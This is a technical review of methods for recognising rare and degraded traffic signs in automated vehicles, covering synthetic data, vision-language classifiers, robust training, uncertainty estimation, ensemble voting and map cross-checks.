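| Training images | Tested on GTSRB | Tested on Synset Signset Germany |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (real) | 99.9 | 89.4 |
| Synset Signset Germany | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| CATERED | 76.4 | 50.0 |

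The network scored an impressive 98.3% without any real training photographs, and the realism of the rendering clearly matters. But it made about 17 times as many errors as the network trained on real images (1.7% against 0.1%). The comparison with real photographs also covers only the 43 GTSRB classes. Developers would most want synthetic images for the other 168 classes, but there is no measurement of how well a network trained on those images recognizes the real signs.

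Sielemann and colleagues list several limitations of the images. The images do not simulate retroreflection, the way a sign reflects headlight beams back towards the car, so night images are likely to be the least realistic. They can't show grey parts of a sign, because the software treats grey as dirt. All the added shadows come from one type of tree, and the dirt doesn't depend on where a sign usually stands. The researchers consider the images good enough for training, but say that test images have to meet considerably higher requirements.

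Mixing real and synthetic images can also teach the network a shortcut. If all images of common signs are photographs and all images of rare signs are renderings, the network can learn to label any rendering as a rare sign. It will then do well on synthetic test images of rare signs and fail on real ones. Adding renderings of common signs to the training set removes the shortcut. A tester can check for the shortcut by giving the network rendered common signs and counting how many it labels as rare.

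### Matching images to descriptions

An ordinary classifier learns the final weights for a rare class almost from scratch, using a few images. CLIP and similar models replace those weights with text. One network $f$ turns the image into a list of numbers, another network $g$ does the same for a description $t_k$ of each class, and the probability of a class depends on the angle between the two lists:

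$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(f(x),\,g(t_k))}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(f(x),\,g(t_j))}}$$

The factor $s$ is learned. Suppose a rare sign forbids trucks from overtaking. Its description shares words with the descriptions of common signs that forbid overtaking and of others that show trucks, so the text places the class roughly where it belongs before the network is trained on any images of it.

CLIP had the smallest drop on rare classes among the six TS-1M networks compared earlier, but that advantage depends on training with sign images. Zhao and colleagues also tested CLIP and two other vision-language models, BLIP and LLaVA, without such training. They varied the text from the bare class name to a full description with the sign's usual setting and the traffic rule. The table shows accuracy in percent:

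| Model | No sign training, names | No sign training, full descriptions | Trained on names, tested on names | Trained on names, tested on full descriptions | Trained and tested on full descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.6 | 9.7 | 95.5 | 67.4 | 95.8 |
| BLIP | 14.3 | 17.5 | 94.5 | 66.4 | 94.8 |
| LLaVA | 10.6 | 17.2 | 94.1 | 83.7 | 97.0 |

Without training on signs, CLIP is about 30 times as accurate as random guessing among 454 classes, but still too inaccurate to use in a car. Training on about a million sign images raises its accuracy to 95.5%. The text may therefore help the network apply what it learns from common signs to rare ones, but it can't fully replace sign data.

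The fifth column shows that CLIP scored 28 points lower with more informative class descriptions, because they differed from the text used in training. Someone maintaining such a system can therefore break the classifier by improving the wording of the descriptions, even without changing the network.

These models are also larger, and CLIP needs 39.7 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet50 and 0.06 billion for MobileNetV3. LLaVA needs more than 6,000 billion. Software can process the text once and store the result. Lu and colleagues report that this raised their classifier's speed from 5 to 72 images per second. However, their results table lists the same speed with and without the stored result, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

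### Looking signs up in a catalogue

Road authorities publish drawings of all their official signs, so an image can be classified by comparing it with them. *SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 303 regulatory signs from Ohio. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, describes the sign in the image. The system compares that description with stored descriptions of the official designs and picks the five closest. A language model then chooses one of the five. Adding a new sign requires only its drawing, with no retraining.

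On the official drawings, the system chose correctly 95.6% of the time. This test is weak because the catalogue descriptions came from the same drawings. On 181 real signs of 20 types, filmed on 72 miles of Ohio roads, the system was right 82.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The correct design was among the five candidates for 96.5% of the real signs, so most errors came from the final choice among them.

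The stored descriptions replace numbers with phrases such as "two-digit number" to make matching easier. All speed limits therefore share one catalogue entry, and the accuracy doesn't include reading the limit, which a car would need another step to do.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and a GPT-5 model scored below 10% when asked to identify the same drawings directly, perhaps partly because official sign codes are hard to recall. Both models date from 2025, so current models may do better.

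SignRAG took four seconds per sign on average and 32 seconds in the worst case. A car at 90 km/h travels 100 metres in four seconds, so SignRAG suits work on recordings better than driving. It could, for instance, suggest labels for rare signs and have people check them.

Many signs also combine several messages, such as a truck ban with hours and a weight limit, or arrows for six lanes with different rules. *SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) tested general models on 195 complex Chinese signs. People accepted a description only if every element was correct. The best model without extra training, InternVL3-78B, had 68.0% of its descriptions accepted.

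They then trained two much smaller models to write a description first and then fill in a structured record, with separate entries for directions, lanes, notices and roadworks. With 726 labelled training signs, both models scored 84.1% on the structured records, up from 38.0% and 43.0%. The better of the two scored 80.0% on descriptions, compared with 70.9% for the same model trained on 5,000 labelled descriptions. The way of labelling therefore seems to matter more than the number of labels.

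An automatic script scored the records and accepted free text more than 80% similar to the correct answer, so a time such as 06:00–22:00 might pass with one wrong digit. For a school zone or a truck ban, a tester should require the numbers to match exactly. The models compared were from 2025, and with 195 signs the scores are uncertain by five points or more.

### Augmentation

Augmentation adds altered copies of training images under their original labels. For TS-1M, Zhao and colleagues rotated, shifted or rescaled 40% of the copies, changed brightness or colour in another 40%, and added blur or noise to the rest. The changes must preserve the sign's meaning. Mirroring, which is harmless for ordinary photographs, turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign with the wrong label.

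Heavy damage raises a similar problem. If blur makes a 30 sign indistinguishable from an 80, a blurred copy labelled 30 trains the network to guess. With equal numbers of unreadable 30s and 80s, the network should learn to give each label a probability of about one half, but a large network can memorise individual copies and become confident in their labels. Generating new random damage in each training pass makes memorisation harder, and leaving out crops that people can't read avoids the problem.

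The study of 13 camera faults showed that the gain can be large when the training and test images have the same kinds of damage. The gain is less certain when the damage differs. AugMix, a widely used method, randomly chains and blends several simple alterations to produce a wide variety of images, but none of them looks much like rain.

### Training on learned snow and rain

Model-based robust training replaces the simple alterations with a generative network $G(x, z)$. It takes a clear image $x$ and a list of numbers $z$ that controls how the snow or rain looks, and returns a damaged version of the same sign. The classifier with parameters $\theta$ then trains on the worst version within a permitted range $Z$:

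$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{z \in Z} L\bigl(f_\theta(G(x,z)),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In the January 2026 comparison on CURE-TSR, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried three ways of handling the inner maximum. The first, which takes the least compute, draws one $z$ at random. The second draws ten and keeps the one with the highest loss. The third starts from some $z$ and takes ten gradient steps towards a higher loss, as an adversarial attack would, but it can change only the weather in the image. They also combined these methods, for example by starting the gradient steps from the worst of ten random draws.

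All methods used the same small network, with two convolutional and two ordinary layers, trained for 100 epochs. The table shows results at level 5, the heaviest snow and rain. Accuracy is in percent and calibration error in percentage points. The level in the first column is the severity of the damage used in training, and a dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

| Training method | Accuracy, rain | Calibration error, rain | Accuracy, snow | Calibration error, snow |
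|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged images only | 57.9 | above 30 | below 70 | above 30 |
| Adversarial training on pixels | 54.0 | above 30 | below 70 | above 30 |
| AugMix | 29.7 | 54.6 | about 55 | 32 |
| One random draw, level 5 | 59.2 | 20–22 | 76.1 | about 20 |
| Worst of ten draws, level 5 | 59.5 | 20–22 | 76.2 | about 20 |
| Gradient steps, level 5 | 62.8 | 20.6 | 75.8 | about 20 |
| One random draw, level 2 | 66.1 | – | – | – |
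| Gradient steps, level 2 | 70.2 | – | – | – |

In snow, the three model-based methods do equally well, so a single random draw is enough. In rain, gradient steps are better. The paper reports that using a single draw loses nothing statistically significant at level 5, but its own test contradicts this for accuracy in rain, where the two level-2 versions differ by 4.1 points (p = 0.016).

The severity used in training matters more than the choice of method. For snow, training at level 5 gave better accuracy in heavy snow, by two or three points for some methods. For rain, training at level 2 was better by about seven points, even though the test images were at level 5. Perhaps the generator's heavy rain hides so much of the sign that the network learns little from it, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. A developer therefore has to try several levels for each kind of damage.

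Calibration improves but stays poor. With gradient steps at level 5, accuracy in the heaviest rain is 62.8% and the calibration error is 20.6 points. If the network is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is therefore about 83%.

These methods make training slower but don't slow the classifier down in the car. Gradient steps take the longest, followed by the worst of ten draws and then the single draw. The combined methods took at least as long to train as gradient steps alone and performed no better in the heaviest weather.

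The comparison is not a full test of AugMix, because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out the part of its usual loss that rewards consistent answers on different versions of an image. The generator also appears to have learned from the same simulated snow and rain as in the test, which AugMix did not use. A natural baseline would be to train directly on some of those damaged images. Kaur and colleagues apparently did that and reached 92.6% in rain over all levels combined. A developer who already has labelled images of real rain may not need the generator. It is more useful when the images of bad weather have no labels or show only common signs.

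In the earlier worked example, heavy rain made up 1% of images. Raising accuracy on those images from about 58% to 70.2% lowers the total failure rate from 1.65% to 1.53%. The same training would cancel that gain if it raised the error rate on clear images, which make up 93% of the total, by only 0.13 percentage points.

### Damage left out of training

The evidence is mixed on whether training on some kinds of damage helps with others. AugMix halved accuracy in heavy rain compared with no augmentation. But according to Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, earlier work found it as good as the model-based methods, or better, for changes in brightness or contrast, which are much closer than rain to what AugMix does to its images. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy in rain, but raised it a great deal in haze.

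It therefore seems unwise to assume any carry-over without measuring it. A tester can leave one kind of damage out of training, test on it and compute

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{A_{\text{others}} - A_{\text{clear}}}{A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{clear}}}$$

where the three accuracies, all measured on the omitted damage, come from networks trained on the other kinds of damage, on clear images only, and on the omitted kind itself. If they are 64%, 58% and 88%, the carry-over is 20%. A negative value means that the training has made things worse. With 12 kinds of damage this takes 25 training runs, which is affordable for a small sign classifier.

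A network that improves only on the kinds of image damage it was trained on will need real images of each condition that nobody thought to simulate.

### Combining remedies for rare signs and for damage

The evidence on how remedies for uncommon signs interact with remedies for degraded images is indirect. Logit adjustment, a remedy for uncommon signs, assumes that each class looks the same on the road as in the training data (*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, 2023), but degraded images violate this assumption.

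In the two-class example, suppose blur moves the average evidence for the common sign from 0 to 1 and for the rare sign from 4 to 3, while the network keeps the boundaries it had for clear images. Among 10,000 blurred images with the same 99-to-1 mix, the unadjusted network misses 56 of the 100 rare signs and misreads 157 common ones as rare. Full adjustment cuts the misses to 16 but raises the false alarms to 1,571. That is about 35 extra false alarms for each additional rare sign recognized, compared with 12 on clear images.

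In the same example, training the network to be less sensitive to blur would move the two averages apart again, so each rescue would cause fewer new errors. So the remedies could well reinforce each other, provided the developer first trains the network to handle damage and then chooses $\tau$ on a validation set that includes damaged images.

They can also interfere through the training data. A developer who has few images of a rare sign may make many blurred and darkened copies of them, but few of common signs. The classifier then learns to treat blur as evidence for the rare class. Applying the same mix of damage to every class avoids this.

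Using a stronger pretrained network may be the safest way to improve accuracy on both rare classes and degraded images. Of the 19 networks Zhao and colleagues tested, CLIP was the most accurate on rare classes and on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, although small crops are only one kind of degradation.

The interaction can be measured directly by training four networks (one with neither remedy, one with each alone and one with both) and comparing their recall on rare signs in damaged images. If recall is 40% with neither remedy, 50% with logit adjustment, 55% with augmentation and 72% with both, the combination gains 32 points, compared with 25 for the sum of the separate gains. The same four networks should also be tested on common signs in damaged images, where the false alarms would appear.

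### What to retest after a change

Each remedy has its own way of going wrong:

| Remedy | Main cost | How failure shows | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling or class weights | A training run | High recall on training images of a rare sign, low recall on new signs of that type | Rare-class recall, split by physical sign |
| Logit adjustment | A few minutes, or a training run | Common signs read as rare | Precision at road frequencies |
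| Active search | Labelling, about 50 images per class and round | New images that all look alike | Recall on signs from an independent source |
| Synthetic signs | Rendering and checking the designs | Good results on renderings only | Rare-class recall on real photographs |
| Image–text matching | More computing in the car | Different answers after a change of wording | The full test set, with the exact text the car will use |
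| Catalogue lookup | Seconds per sign | The correct design missing from the shortlist | Share of real signs with the correct design on the shortlist |
| Augmentation | Longer training | Gains only on the damage used | Damage left out of training, and clear images |
| Learned snow and rain | Examples of the weather, and longer training | Higher accuracy with confidence still too high | Accuracy and calibration at every severity |

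The old and new networks should classify the same test signs, because that makes small differences easier to detect. The comparison should count each physical sign once and ignore those that both networks get right or both get wrong. If the new network corrects nine of the old one's errors and makes five new ones, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.42 in a two-sided sign test). With 30 corrected and 12 new errors, chance is an unlikely explanation (p below 0.01). Even when the new network makes fewer errors in total, its new errors should still be rated by severity.

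Trying many remedies on the same test signs also makes the best-scoring one look better than it is, especially for small classes. A developer can use a validation set to choose $\tau$, the damage levels and the mix of synthetic images, and keep a separate set of physical signs for one final test.

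## Detecting a likely misreading while driving

Better training does not eliminate misreadings, so a vehicle also needs a way to detect and reject doubtful classifications. Any such check rejects some correct classifications too, and missing a sign can be as dangerous as misreading it.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest check accepts an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The best threshold depends on the harm of the two errors. Say that acting on a wrong reading costs $c_w$ and leaving a sign unread costs $c_u$. If the confidence $p$ is well calibrated, acting on the answer costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, so the vehicle should reject it when

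$$p < 1 - \frac{c_u}{c_w}$$

The threshold is 0.9 when a wrong reading does ten times as much harm as an unread sign, but zero when the two are equally harmful, because guessing is then no worse than leaving the sign unread.

Weiss and Tonella tested this on European signs in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021). Their network read only 81% of the test images correctly, which is low by current standards. They used validation images to set thresholds that would reject about 1% or 10% of the correct answers. They ignored wrong answers in this step because errors on validation images may not resemble the errors that occur later. The table converts their results to counts per 100 images. Its last three columns count an unread image as one unit of harm and a wrong reading as one, two or ten units.

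| Correct answers given up | Images accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Harm, wrong = 1 | Harm, wrong = 2 | Harm, wrong = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no threshold) | 100 | 19.0 | 0 | 19.0 | 38.0 | 190.0 |
| About 1% | 89 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 19.9 | 28.8 | 100.0 |
| About 10% | 75 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 47.5 |

The looser threshold removes more than half of the wrong answers and hardly any correct ones. The stricter one removes about seven more wrong answers, but also about seven more correct ones. It is worth using if a wrong reading does at least 2.1 times as much harm as an unread image.

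On artificially altered sign images, the same thresholds accepted fewer images (85% and 70%), and the accepted answers were as accurate as before. But the alterations were mild, lowering unfiltered accuracy only from 81% to 79%. Stronger damage to handwritten digits cut accuracy from 96% to 74%. At the looser threshold, 16% of the accepted answers were then wrong, compared with 3% on undamaged digits.

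The overall share of unread images can be low even when many images of a rare class go unread. Training lowers the scores of rare classes, so even correct answers for them tend to have lower confidence. If a confidence threshold leaves unread 1% of common signs and 25% of a rare class that makes up one sign in 1,000, the overall share is still only 1.02%. Testers should therefore report the unread share for each class.

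### A decorative board at 89% confidence

A confidence threshold cannot catch a misreading that has higher confidence than many correct answers without rejecting those answers too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) reports an example from Indian roads. Its system, Edge-TSR, finds signs in video, tracks each one across frames and classifies it with a ResNet50 trained on 41 classes. In a video recorded to test it on unfamiliar signs, the system classified a large decorative blue board as a direction sign with 89% confidence. The direction signs in its training data were also blue rectangles with white text.

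In the same video, the system labelled two real direction boards of unfamiliar design as "direction" with only 50% and 52% confidence. A threshold of 60% would reject these two real signs and accept the decoration. A threshold of 90% would reject all three, but it would also reject some of the correct readings that Mishra and colleagues show from a rainy drive, which have confidences between 85% and 93%.

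Edge-TSR also has a safeguard against labels that flicker between frames. It stores the last five readings of each sign and locks a label that appears in at least three of them with an average confidence above 60%. A different label can replace the locked one only if it also appears three times and its average confidence is more than five points higher. If the readings of the blue board average 89%, a correction needs an average above 94%. Readings of "unknown" can't displace the label, so the safeguard protects a confident error as well as a correct reading.

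The table shows results from four videos, in percent. Accuracy here is the share of all visible signs that the system both found and named correctly. The detection score (mean average precision) measures how well the system found the signs, and precision is averaged over classes.

| Video | Detection score | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| City traffic at night | 73.12 | 75.23 | 75.33 |
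| Rain | 61.20 | 54.14 | 68.64 |
| Rural roads without street lights | 56.60 | 68.12 | 62.10 |
| Unfamiliar signs | 59.44 | 24.04 | 37.05 |

On the dark roads, the detector missed many signs, but the classifier did fairly well on those the detector found. Mishra and colleagues suggest that signs reflect headlights, which makes them readable in the cropped image even when their surroundings are black. On the unfamiliar signs, detection was slightly better than on the dark roads, but accuracy was 25 points lower, so most of the additional errors came from the classifier. The video of unfamiliar signs mixes unlisted signs with listed signs of unusual design, and the results don't separate the two.

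The first three results may be too high because the training images come from the same recordings, so the network may have trained on some of the same physical signs. The video of unfamiliar signs does not have this overlap.

The team also took the system on a 55-minute, 26 km drive, mainly to test how fast it ran and how hot it got. At the top speed of 71 km/h, the car moved about 4 metres between readings. A few signs left the camera's view before the system had enough readings to lock a label.

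### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper estimates a classifier's chance of error from the conditions in which it is used, without examining the network's internals. Developers run the classifier on labelled images with known conditions, such as the amount of rain, darkness and blur. A decision tree uses these conditions to split the images into groups, such as "dark with heavy rain", so that images within a group have similar error rates. The developers then count the errors in each group on a second set of images and compute an upper limit on the group's error rate. On the road, the vehicle identifies an image's group and looks up the limit.

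The wrapper can also check whether the classifier is being used in the intended area, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with Germany's borders. The decision tree sorts images into groups with sharp boundaries, so slightly more rain can move an image into another group and abruptly change the uncertainty estimate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses this weakness.

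In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested uncertainty wrappers on GTSRB tracks. They added nine simulated conditions, including rain, haze, darkness, dirt on the sign and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. They cut each track to ten images, and the classifier misread 7.89% of all the resulting images. Their best wrapper, which also used earlier images from the track, put the chance of error at no more than 0.72% in 65.9% of cases, with a stated confidence of 99.9%.

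The reliability of that limit depends on how independent the images are. If they were fully independent, 956 images without an error would be enough to support it. But the images used to compute the limits came from only 392 tracks, each repeated in 28 simulated settings. If errors on one physical sign always occurred together, even having no errors on any of the 392 tracks would not support a limit below 1.7%.

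A simulation also records its conditions exactly, whereas a car has to estimate rain or dirt from its sensors. A wrapper uses these conditions, not the content of the crop, so on a clear day it would probably have accepted the reading of the decorative board.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Another kind of detector asks whether an input resembles the training images at all. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that designers used to rely on a probability threshold, assuming that unknown inputs would get low probabilities. Some unknown images get high ones, as the blue board did. One alternative looks at the network's last layer before the scores and measures how far the image's features $f(x)$ are from the average features $\mu_k$ of each class:

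$$d(x) = \min_k \;(f(x)-\mu_k)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_k)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary within a class. The vehicle rejects the image if $d(x)$ is too large.

This measure puts rare classes at a disadvantage even when their signs vary no more than those of other classes. The average of $n$ independent training signs lies closer to those signs than to new ones. The expected squared distance is proportional to $1 - 1/n$ for a training sign and $1 + 1/n$ for a new one. The smallest GTSRB classes have seven training signs, so their expected squared distance is a third larger for a new sign than for a training sign (8/7 against 6/7). For the largest class, with 75 signs, the difference is under 3%. The gap for rare classes is probably wider in practice, because seven signs rarely include a faded one, a tilted one and an electronic one.

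*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) shows how much data a cautious method can need. It computed upper and lower bounds on the class probabilities for ten GTSRB signs. After 1,000 training images, the bounds were tight enough to trust at most one of the ten readings. After 10,000, they were tight enough to trust two more, but at least one reading was still too uncertain.

Checking the predicted class against the sign's colour and shape can also reveal a likely misreading. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) trained separate networks to predict the class, shape and colour of GTSRB signs, then combined them with rules such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". If the class network returns "stop" and the shape network returns "triangle", the input is suspicious. The simplest version had an AUROC above 86%, meaning it would rate a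 random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one in more than 86% of pairs. That is well above chance but too weak to use alone. The method needs no extra labelling, though, because the colour and shape of every class are known in advance.

These rules would not catch the decorative board, which had the right colour and shape for a direction sign. They would also wrongly reject a Japanese stop sign, which is a red triangle, if the rule for "stop" listed only octagons. A detector of this kind flags whatever doesn't match its designers' expectations, which can include valid signs as well as billboards.

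Most of the crops that even a good detector rejects will be valid signs, because valid signs far outnumber other objects. For example, 10,000 crops might show 9,850 common signs, 50 rare signs and 100 other objects, such as billboards. A detector that rejects 2% of the common signs, 30% of the rare signs and 80% of the other objects would reject 197, 15 and 80 crops respectively. Nearly three quarters of the rejected crops would be valid signs, and a rare sign would be 15 times as likely to be rejected as a common one. Raising the detector's threshold would make it accept more rare signs, but also more billboards.

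Detectors can look for image damage instead. Atif's thesis, *Robust Recognition of Objects in the Safety Critical Systems* (2023), used such a detector to decide whether to classify an image or warn the user that it was too degraded. This improved the results even for classifiers already trained on damaged images, but left some images unclassified. *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compared five remedies for camera faults and found the same tradeoff. Detectors of damage and of likely errors discarded a large share of the images that the classifier would have misread, along with some that it would have read correctly.

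### Combining the images of one track

A car takes many images of a sign, so it can classify each one and use the most common result. In the study of uncertainty wrappers, a majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. By the tenth image it was 3.69%, partly because the sign appeared larger by then.

A vehicle that treats the errors in ten readings of a sign as independent will be far too confident in the result. If each reading has an 8% chance of being wrong, independence would make the chance that all ten are wrong about one in 90 billion, but the measured error rate is 3.69%. Rain, dirt and darkness usually last for the whole approach, so errors tend to occur together.

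Groß and colleagues compared four ways of combining the separate estimates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated chance of error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from underestimating the chance of error.

| Estimate for the whole track | Brier score | Overconfidence |
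|---|---|---|
| Product of the chances of error | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest chance of error | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest chance of error | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper that uses the track | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product has a better Brier score than the highest single estimate but is far more overconfident, so a developer who looked only at the Brier score could choose a dangerous method. The wrapper did best on both measures. Its decision tree uses the share of readings that agree with the current answer, the sum of their certainties, the number of readings and the number of different answers. The first two alone scored as well as all four.

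A second classifier can also learn to combine results from several images. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) gave such a classifier the class probabilities from a sliding window of three images. They used German, Belgian and Italian signs in nine broad categories and trained only on undamaged images. The best single networks scored 99.35%, 99.72% and 96.03% on undamaged images from the three countries. With the window, the best combinations scored 100% on all three.

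They then applied the 13 camera faults described earlier. On the German signs, the window with one network still scored 100% under blur, condensation, dirt, dead pixels, chromatic aberration and missing demosaicing. It helped much less with noise, ice, a broken lens or extreme brightness. Adding more networks to the window reduced errors under some faults and increased them under others.

There are reasons to discount these scores somewhat. Telling nine categories apart by shape and colour is easy, and the published results give the best of many combinations for each fault. A developer doesn't know in advance which fault will occur, so one combination must handle all of them. The test sets also contain too few physical signs for a perfect score to rule out rare failures. The earlier study *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* also reported perfect scores, with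 windows of only two images.

The Edge-TSR results, from continuous video with 41 classes, are less encouraging. On the city video, voting alone raised accuracy from 64.75% to 65.17%, and voting with locked labels raised it to 75.33%. But adding Edge-TSR's tracking, locking and filtering to another sign recogniser, YOLO-TS, lowered accuracy from 72.90% to 66.98%. The tracker dropped some uncertain detections, and a filter for small advertisements relabelled others as unknown.

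### Combining several classifiers

Three classifiers can vote on the same image. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725$$

so the vote fails on about 0.7% of images, assuming that classifiers that err return the same wrong sign. If the three always fail on the same images, the vote fails on 5%, and the second and third classifiers are useless. Voting can even make things worse. If every failure involved exactly two of the three, the vote would be wrong on 7.5% of images.

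Real classifiers lie somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Let a share $c$ of images defeat all three, and let each classifier fail independently on the rest with probability $e$. The vote then fails with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,(3e^2 - 2e^3)$$

If each classifier is wrong on 5% of images and all three misread the same 1%, the vote fails on 1.5% of images. If all three misread the same 4%, the vote fails on 4.0%, which removes most of the benefit of voting.

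Shared training data is one source of such failures. If the data contains no electronic speed-limit signs, three networks trained on it will probably all have trouble reading them, however different their designs. Training the networks on different data helps. Dirt on the sign can also cause such failures, because it hides the same digit from every network in every image of the track. A second camera may help if one lens is dirty, but not if the dirt is on the sign.

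Gao and colleagues tested several kinds of vote with AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same undamaged GTSRB images. A simple majority vote counts only the returned classes. Soft voting adds up the probabilities, and weighted soft voting first multiplies them by a weight for each network:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, p_{ik}$$

Each weight is inversely proportional to the network's risk score, calculated from a severity matrix. EfficientNetB0 got 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. The table gives the results on 6,315 test images:

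| Method | Accuracy | All errors | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 118 | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 134 | 17 | 56 |
| Soft voting | 98.32% | 106 | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.40% | 101 | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote was worse than the best network alone because the two weaker networks could outvote it. The three networks also often failed on the same images. The majority vote can only be wrong when at least two networks are wrong. Given their error rates, this would happen on about 19 images if the errors were independent, but the vote was wrong on 134.

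Weighted soft voting made six fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0, which is encouraging, but six images could all show the same physical sign. The team also split the test images at random, then set the weights on one half and measured the results on the other, so both halves probably show the same signs.

A weighted vote on the returned classes alone would have been pointless because EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight, so the other two models could never change the outcome. The result should equal EfficientNetB0's own 98.13%, so the published figure of 97.13% is probably a misprint.

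All three networks have to run on every image, which takes more computing in the car. A developer should check whether one stronger network would do better with the same amount of computing.

### Checking a reading against a map

A map gives the vehicle an expectation before it sees the sign. Take a road where the map shows a limit of 80 and the classifier reads 50. Ignoring all other signs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the sign really shows 50:

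$$P(50 \mid \text{reads } 50) = \frac{\pi_{50}\,q_{50,50}}{\pi_{50}\,q_{50,50} + \pi_{80}\,q_{80,50}}$$

Here $\pi_{50}$ and $\pi_{80}$ are the probabilities of each sign given the map, and $q_{jk}$ is the chance that the classifier reads sign $j$ as $k$. The numbers below are invented:

| Situation | Sign is 80, given the map | Sign is 50, given the map | 80 read as 50 | 50 read as 50 | Probability that it is 50 |
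|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road, clear | 98% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 98% | 83% |
| Ordinary road, heavy rain | 98% | 0.5% | 5% | 60% | 6% |
| Roadworks, clear | 60% | 30% | 0.1% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Roadworks, heavy rain | 60% | 30% | 5% | 60% | 86% |

When the classifier and the map give different speed limits, the classifier may have misread the sign or the map may be outdated. A vehicle that always followed the map would ignore temporary limits at roadworks, where workers may be standing beside the traffic, but always following the classifier would give no protection from misreadings in the rain. The vehicle therefore needs some evidence of roadworks besides the speed limit sign, such as cones, barriers, warning signs or a traffic report.

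Some maps take their speed limits from signs read by cars' cameras. If those cars use the same classifier, the map may contain the same misreading, so agreement between the map and the camera doesn't confirm that the reading is correct. A limit from the road authority's records is a better check. If the map and the classifier repeatedly disagree at one place, it is worth having a person check which is wrong.

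### Acting without a trusted reading

After rejecting a reading, the vehicle still has to decide what to do. Weiss and Tonella mention stopping at the side of the road as a possible fallback for a self-driving car. For one unread sign, that would usually be excessive, and on a motorway it could be dangerous. If 1% of signs remain unread and a car passes 500 a day, it needs a fallback five times a day. If the fallback is to warn the driver, a driver who gets that many warnings may start to ignore them.

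People can check doubtful answers when there is no hurry. *Robust Classification System with Reliability Prediction for Semi-Automatic Traffic-Sign Inventory Systems* describes a system that marked over 80% of its correct results, and none of its errors, as reliable, so people had to check only the rest. A moving car has a few seconds at most for such a check, and a remote assistant can also give the wrong answer, as happened in the Waymo case in Austin.

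Often the car only needs to find an action that is acceptable for every plausible reading. If the sign shows either 60 or 80, the car can slow gently to 60. If the sign is red and octagonal but otherwise unreadable, the car can prepare to stop. When nothing about the sign is clear, the car shouldn't speed up. Keeping to the previous limit may also be unsafe, because the new sign may lower it, so the car should check the map and the surrounding traffic.

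A car that waits until it is certain of a sign can brake too late. Slowing from 90 to 50 km/h at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared takes 108 metres, but in the earlier camera example a sign is only 30 pixels wide at 30 metres. A car that starts braking there is still doing 81 km/h when it passes the sign. Instead, the car can ease off the accelerator when it first plausibly reads 50, then brake once later images confirm the reading. If the first reading was wrong, the car loses only a few seconds.

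The car should also save the rejected images and their tracks. Many will show ordinary signs in bad weather, but rare and unlisted signs will be overrepresented, so the saved images are a good source of new training images.
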